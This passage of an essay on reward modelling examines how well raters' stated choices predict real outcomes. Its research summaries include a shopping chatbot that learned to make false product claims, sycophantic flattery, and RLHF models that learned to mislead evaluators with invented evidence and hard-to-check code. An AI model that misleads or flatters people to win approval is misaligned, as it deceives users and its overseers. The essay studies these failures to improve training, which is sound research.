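| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Two applicants in prose, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in prose | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
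| Two in a table, must choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

A model fitted to the votes themselves reaches a correlation of 0.58, so the best survey design comes fairly close to that limit. In the referendums, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia met 15 to 19 points more opposition than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best design reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The design that described one applicant in prose, which looked most like the real leaflets, did not show it.

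Hainmueller and colleagues think that seeing two applicants at once made respondents pay more attention. Of those who saw two in a table, 56% accepted every applicant, compared with 70% of those who saw one. Part of this difference may arise because respondents who saw two applicants on each of ten screens had twice as many chances to reject somebody. But the paired designs also estimated the origin penalty more accurately, which supports the usual practice of showing raters two replies side by side.

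Most reward modelling data, though, come from the format in the second row, where the rater must choose one. That format did worse than letting people accept or reject each applicant, mainly because it greatly exaggerated the advantage of long residence. Asking raters whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which is better, might therefore improve the data. The answers about acceptability couldn't be taken at face value, because even the best design predicted that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, when voters had rejected 37%.

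The last row shows why it matters who does the rating. The university sample answered the same kind of question as the respondents in the second row, but their answers implied no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants. A reward model could predict such a sample's choices perfectly and still mispredict the choices of the people who will use the outputs it selects.

*Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024), a German study, found much less agreement between surveys and conduct. The researchers sent 3,002 invented applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 responded. Applicants with Turkish names were 7 points less likely than those with German names to get a real invitation, but the difference in the survey was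 only 0.1 points. Having dropped out of college made no clear difference to real invitations (+2.8 points, within the range of chance), but it lowered applicants' results in the survey by 5 points.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain this. If 15% of answers were slips, as Clayton and colleagues' repeated questions imply for political surveys, a 7-point penalty would only shrink to 4.9 points. The result was much the same among employers who took longer over each applicant, and among those who scored low on a test of how much they wanted to look good. It also didn't change when Forster and Neugebauer compared only employers who had taken part in both halves of the study.

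The Swiss survey also dealt with a sensitive subject and involved a ten-year gap, so it is hard to predict which stated choices will match what people do. Reward modellers can't settle this by measuring accuracy on more stated choices. They need some cases in which people act on a reply and someone records the result.

### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran something close to this test. Two hundred people each shopped with the help of a chatbot. They had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could find out whether a product met it only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

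Half the participants used a chatbot trained on preferences that a simulated customer expressed right after the conversation. The other half used one trained on preferences that the simulated customer expressed after seeing how the purchase turned out. A participant's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a product that met the requirement, utility was the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

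| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within the margin of error for a hundred people in each group. But people who used the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. It had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. For that chatbot, people's first ratings didn't correlate significantly with how well they did.

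Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. In the simulations, an AI system, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the training preferences. Training on its first impressions steadily raised the customer's satisfaction while its actual utility fell. The same model gave much more useful feedback once it had seen the outcome, so what the rater knew at the time mattered more than whether it was human.

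Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could sometimes harm the people involved, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcomes. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, but not on what the chatbot said about it. So even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't earn a better rating by misleading the customer into expecting too much.

Shopping for a television with one fixed requirement is an easy case, because the outcome is known at once and nobody could dispute it. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of those years could be badly mistaken. The participants were also assigned their requirements and could ask only about the required feature or the price, and the chatbot's replies were generated in advance. Even so, the experiment measured outcomes, which pairwise accuracy can't,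 and it could be repeated with replies chosen by different reward models. A developer could give each person the reply that one of the models selects, then compare the models by how often people's purchases are returned or their programs fail.

### Flattery, confidence and persuasive mistakes

Raters' weaknesses do the most harm when they all favor the same kind of answer. Suppose a policy gives a right but hesitant answer 70% of the time and a wrong but confident one 30% of the time, and 62% of raters prefer the confident answer. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher. Training with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1 then raises the share of wrong answers to 41%, and a $\beta$ of 0.25 raises it to 76%. A reward model that scored the two answers equally would have left the share at 30%.

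People seem to favour some features of this kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising replies for a model of these preferences sometimes made them less truthful.

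Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models at the time, because the update had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF also produces mistakes that are harder to spot than flattery. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. In the other task, a language model wrote a program, and student evaluators could run it on their own tests. Evaluators judged 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

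| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

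Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators did make an effort. They used their full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. They also earned more for correct verdicts (twice as much in the passage task), so their incentives were similar to those of the diners in the Chinese restaurant.

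After training, the arguments about passages contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running a few tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed an evaluator's first test, while the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's.

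### A dispute over the passage experiment

The results for passages are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the language model had received only the beginning of each passage during training. In nearly nine cases out of ten, that wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

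They repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer language model that reasoned before answering. When the language model and the reward model could both see the whole passage, accuracy rose to over 70%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result also depended on details other than the missing text.

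The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. That worry is realistic, but the language model was also missing text, which is harder to defend because a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to persuade. The experiment is good evidence that a language model becomes more persuasive when neither it nor its judge has access to the facts, but poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes answers more misleading.

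Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The programming task also had missing text, but only in about a third of cases, and they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for feedback from users has made some commercial systems misleading. They doubt that feedback from hired annotators does the same, because annotators don't ask the questions themselves and may have less reason to reward a reply for pleasing them.

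### Improving the judgments

One response is to teach people how to give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes that a vehicle took in a simple game. The vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A rater might prefer the route that has earned more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions, such as heading straight for the goal. An algorithm that assumes raters use one of these standards will learn the wrong reward from people who use the other.

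The researchers tried three ways of making people's choices match the algorithm's assumption. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but this requires knowing the reward that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training people to apply a given standard also worked well, but in a follow-up, people who had to apply the training to a new game did not conform to one of the standards at all, possibly from fatigue. Rewording the question took the least effort and helped only in some settings.

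These methods change how people express what they want, not what they want. They would help when raters misunderstand the task, which may be common. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgments because they knew a system would learn from their answers. But a rater who understands the question may still not know which of two programs works. Closer agreement with the assumed model would then raise pairwise accuracy without making raters' approval a better guide to quality.

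Expert raters with plenty of time should do better. The answer key for the passages came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and they were reliable enough that researchers treated their answers as correct. Expertise may not be enough without time, since the evaluators who had three minutes included teachers, writers and editors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, so their experiment can't show how much a more skilled group would have helped.

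Developers can avoid relying on raters' judgments where a computer can check the answer. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models made fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. But the check has to be thorough. Their programming model learned to mislead people when its reward came from an automatic check that used only the two easiest tests for each problem, while the full benchmark has 34 per problem on average.

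Many replies can be checked only in part. Tests can show whether a program works, for example, but not whether it is easy to read. People are good judges of whether they find it readable. A developer could first discard the programs that fail a thorough set of tests, then use a reward model fitted to human preferences to choose among the rest. If all the remaining programs work, a preference for confident explanations can do only limited harm.

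### Taste, luck and other people

Some replies have no correct answer to check against. If a user asks for a birthday poem, reads two, and prefers the first, it is hard to say in what sense the second could be better. One view is that quality in matters of taste is informed preference, meaning what people would choose if they understood the options and their consequences. A developer who rejects this view needs another standard, which will often be the developer's own taste.

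The same idea can apply to some practical advice. The shoppers changed their ratings when they learned that their televisions lacked 8K resolution, and their second opinion is the better guide to what they wanted. The idea also explains what is wrong with a false compliment, if the person would not have enjoyed it knowing it was false. It is harder to apply to someone who knows that a chatbot flatters everyone and likes it anyway. If quality is only informed preference, then flattery is good for that person. Anyone who disagrees must believe that some things are bad for people even when they knowingly choose them.

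Knowing the outcome can also mislead raters. In another version of the driving game, the vehicle can enter a tunnel that sends it to a random exit, and one exit deducts 50 points. Avoiding the tunnel is the better choice, but a driver who takes it and is lucky may still finish ahead. Raters who judge by results would prefer the lucky driver, and a system trained on their choices could learn to gamble. The average over many drives would reflect the unlucky exits, but a rater usually sees only one drive. To judge a risky decision, raters need to know the other possible outcomes as well as the actual one.

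Informed preference is least convincing as a standard when the choice affects someone else. The Swiss voters had descriptions of the applicants, voted in secret and knew that the result would count. A survey that perfectly reproduced their votes, including the penalty against applicants from Turkey, would have passed every test of external validity, even though the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin. A reward model fitted to those votes could be just as accurate, and the applicants it rejected would have good reason to object.
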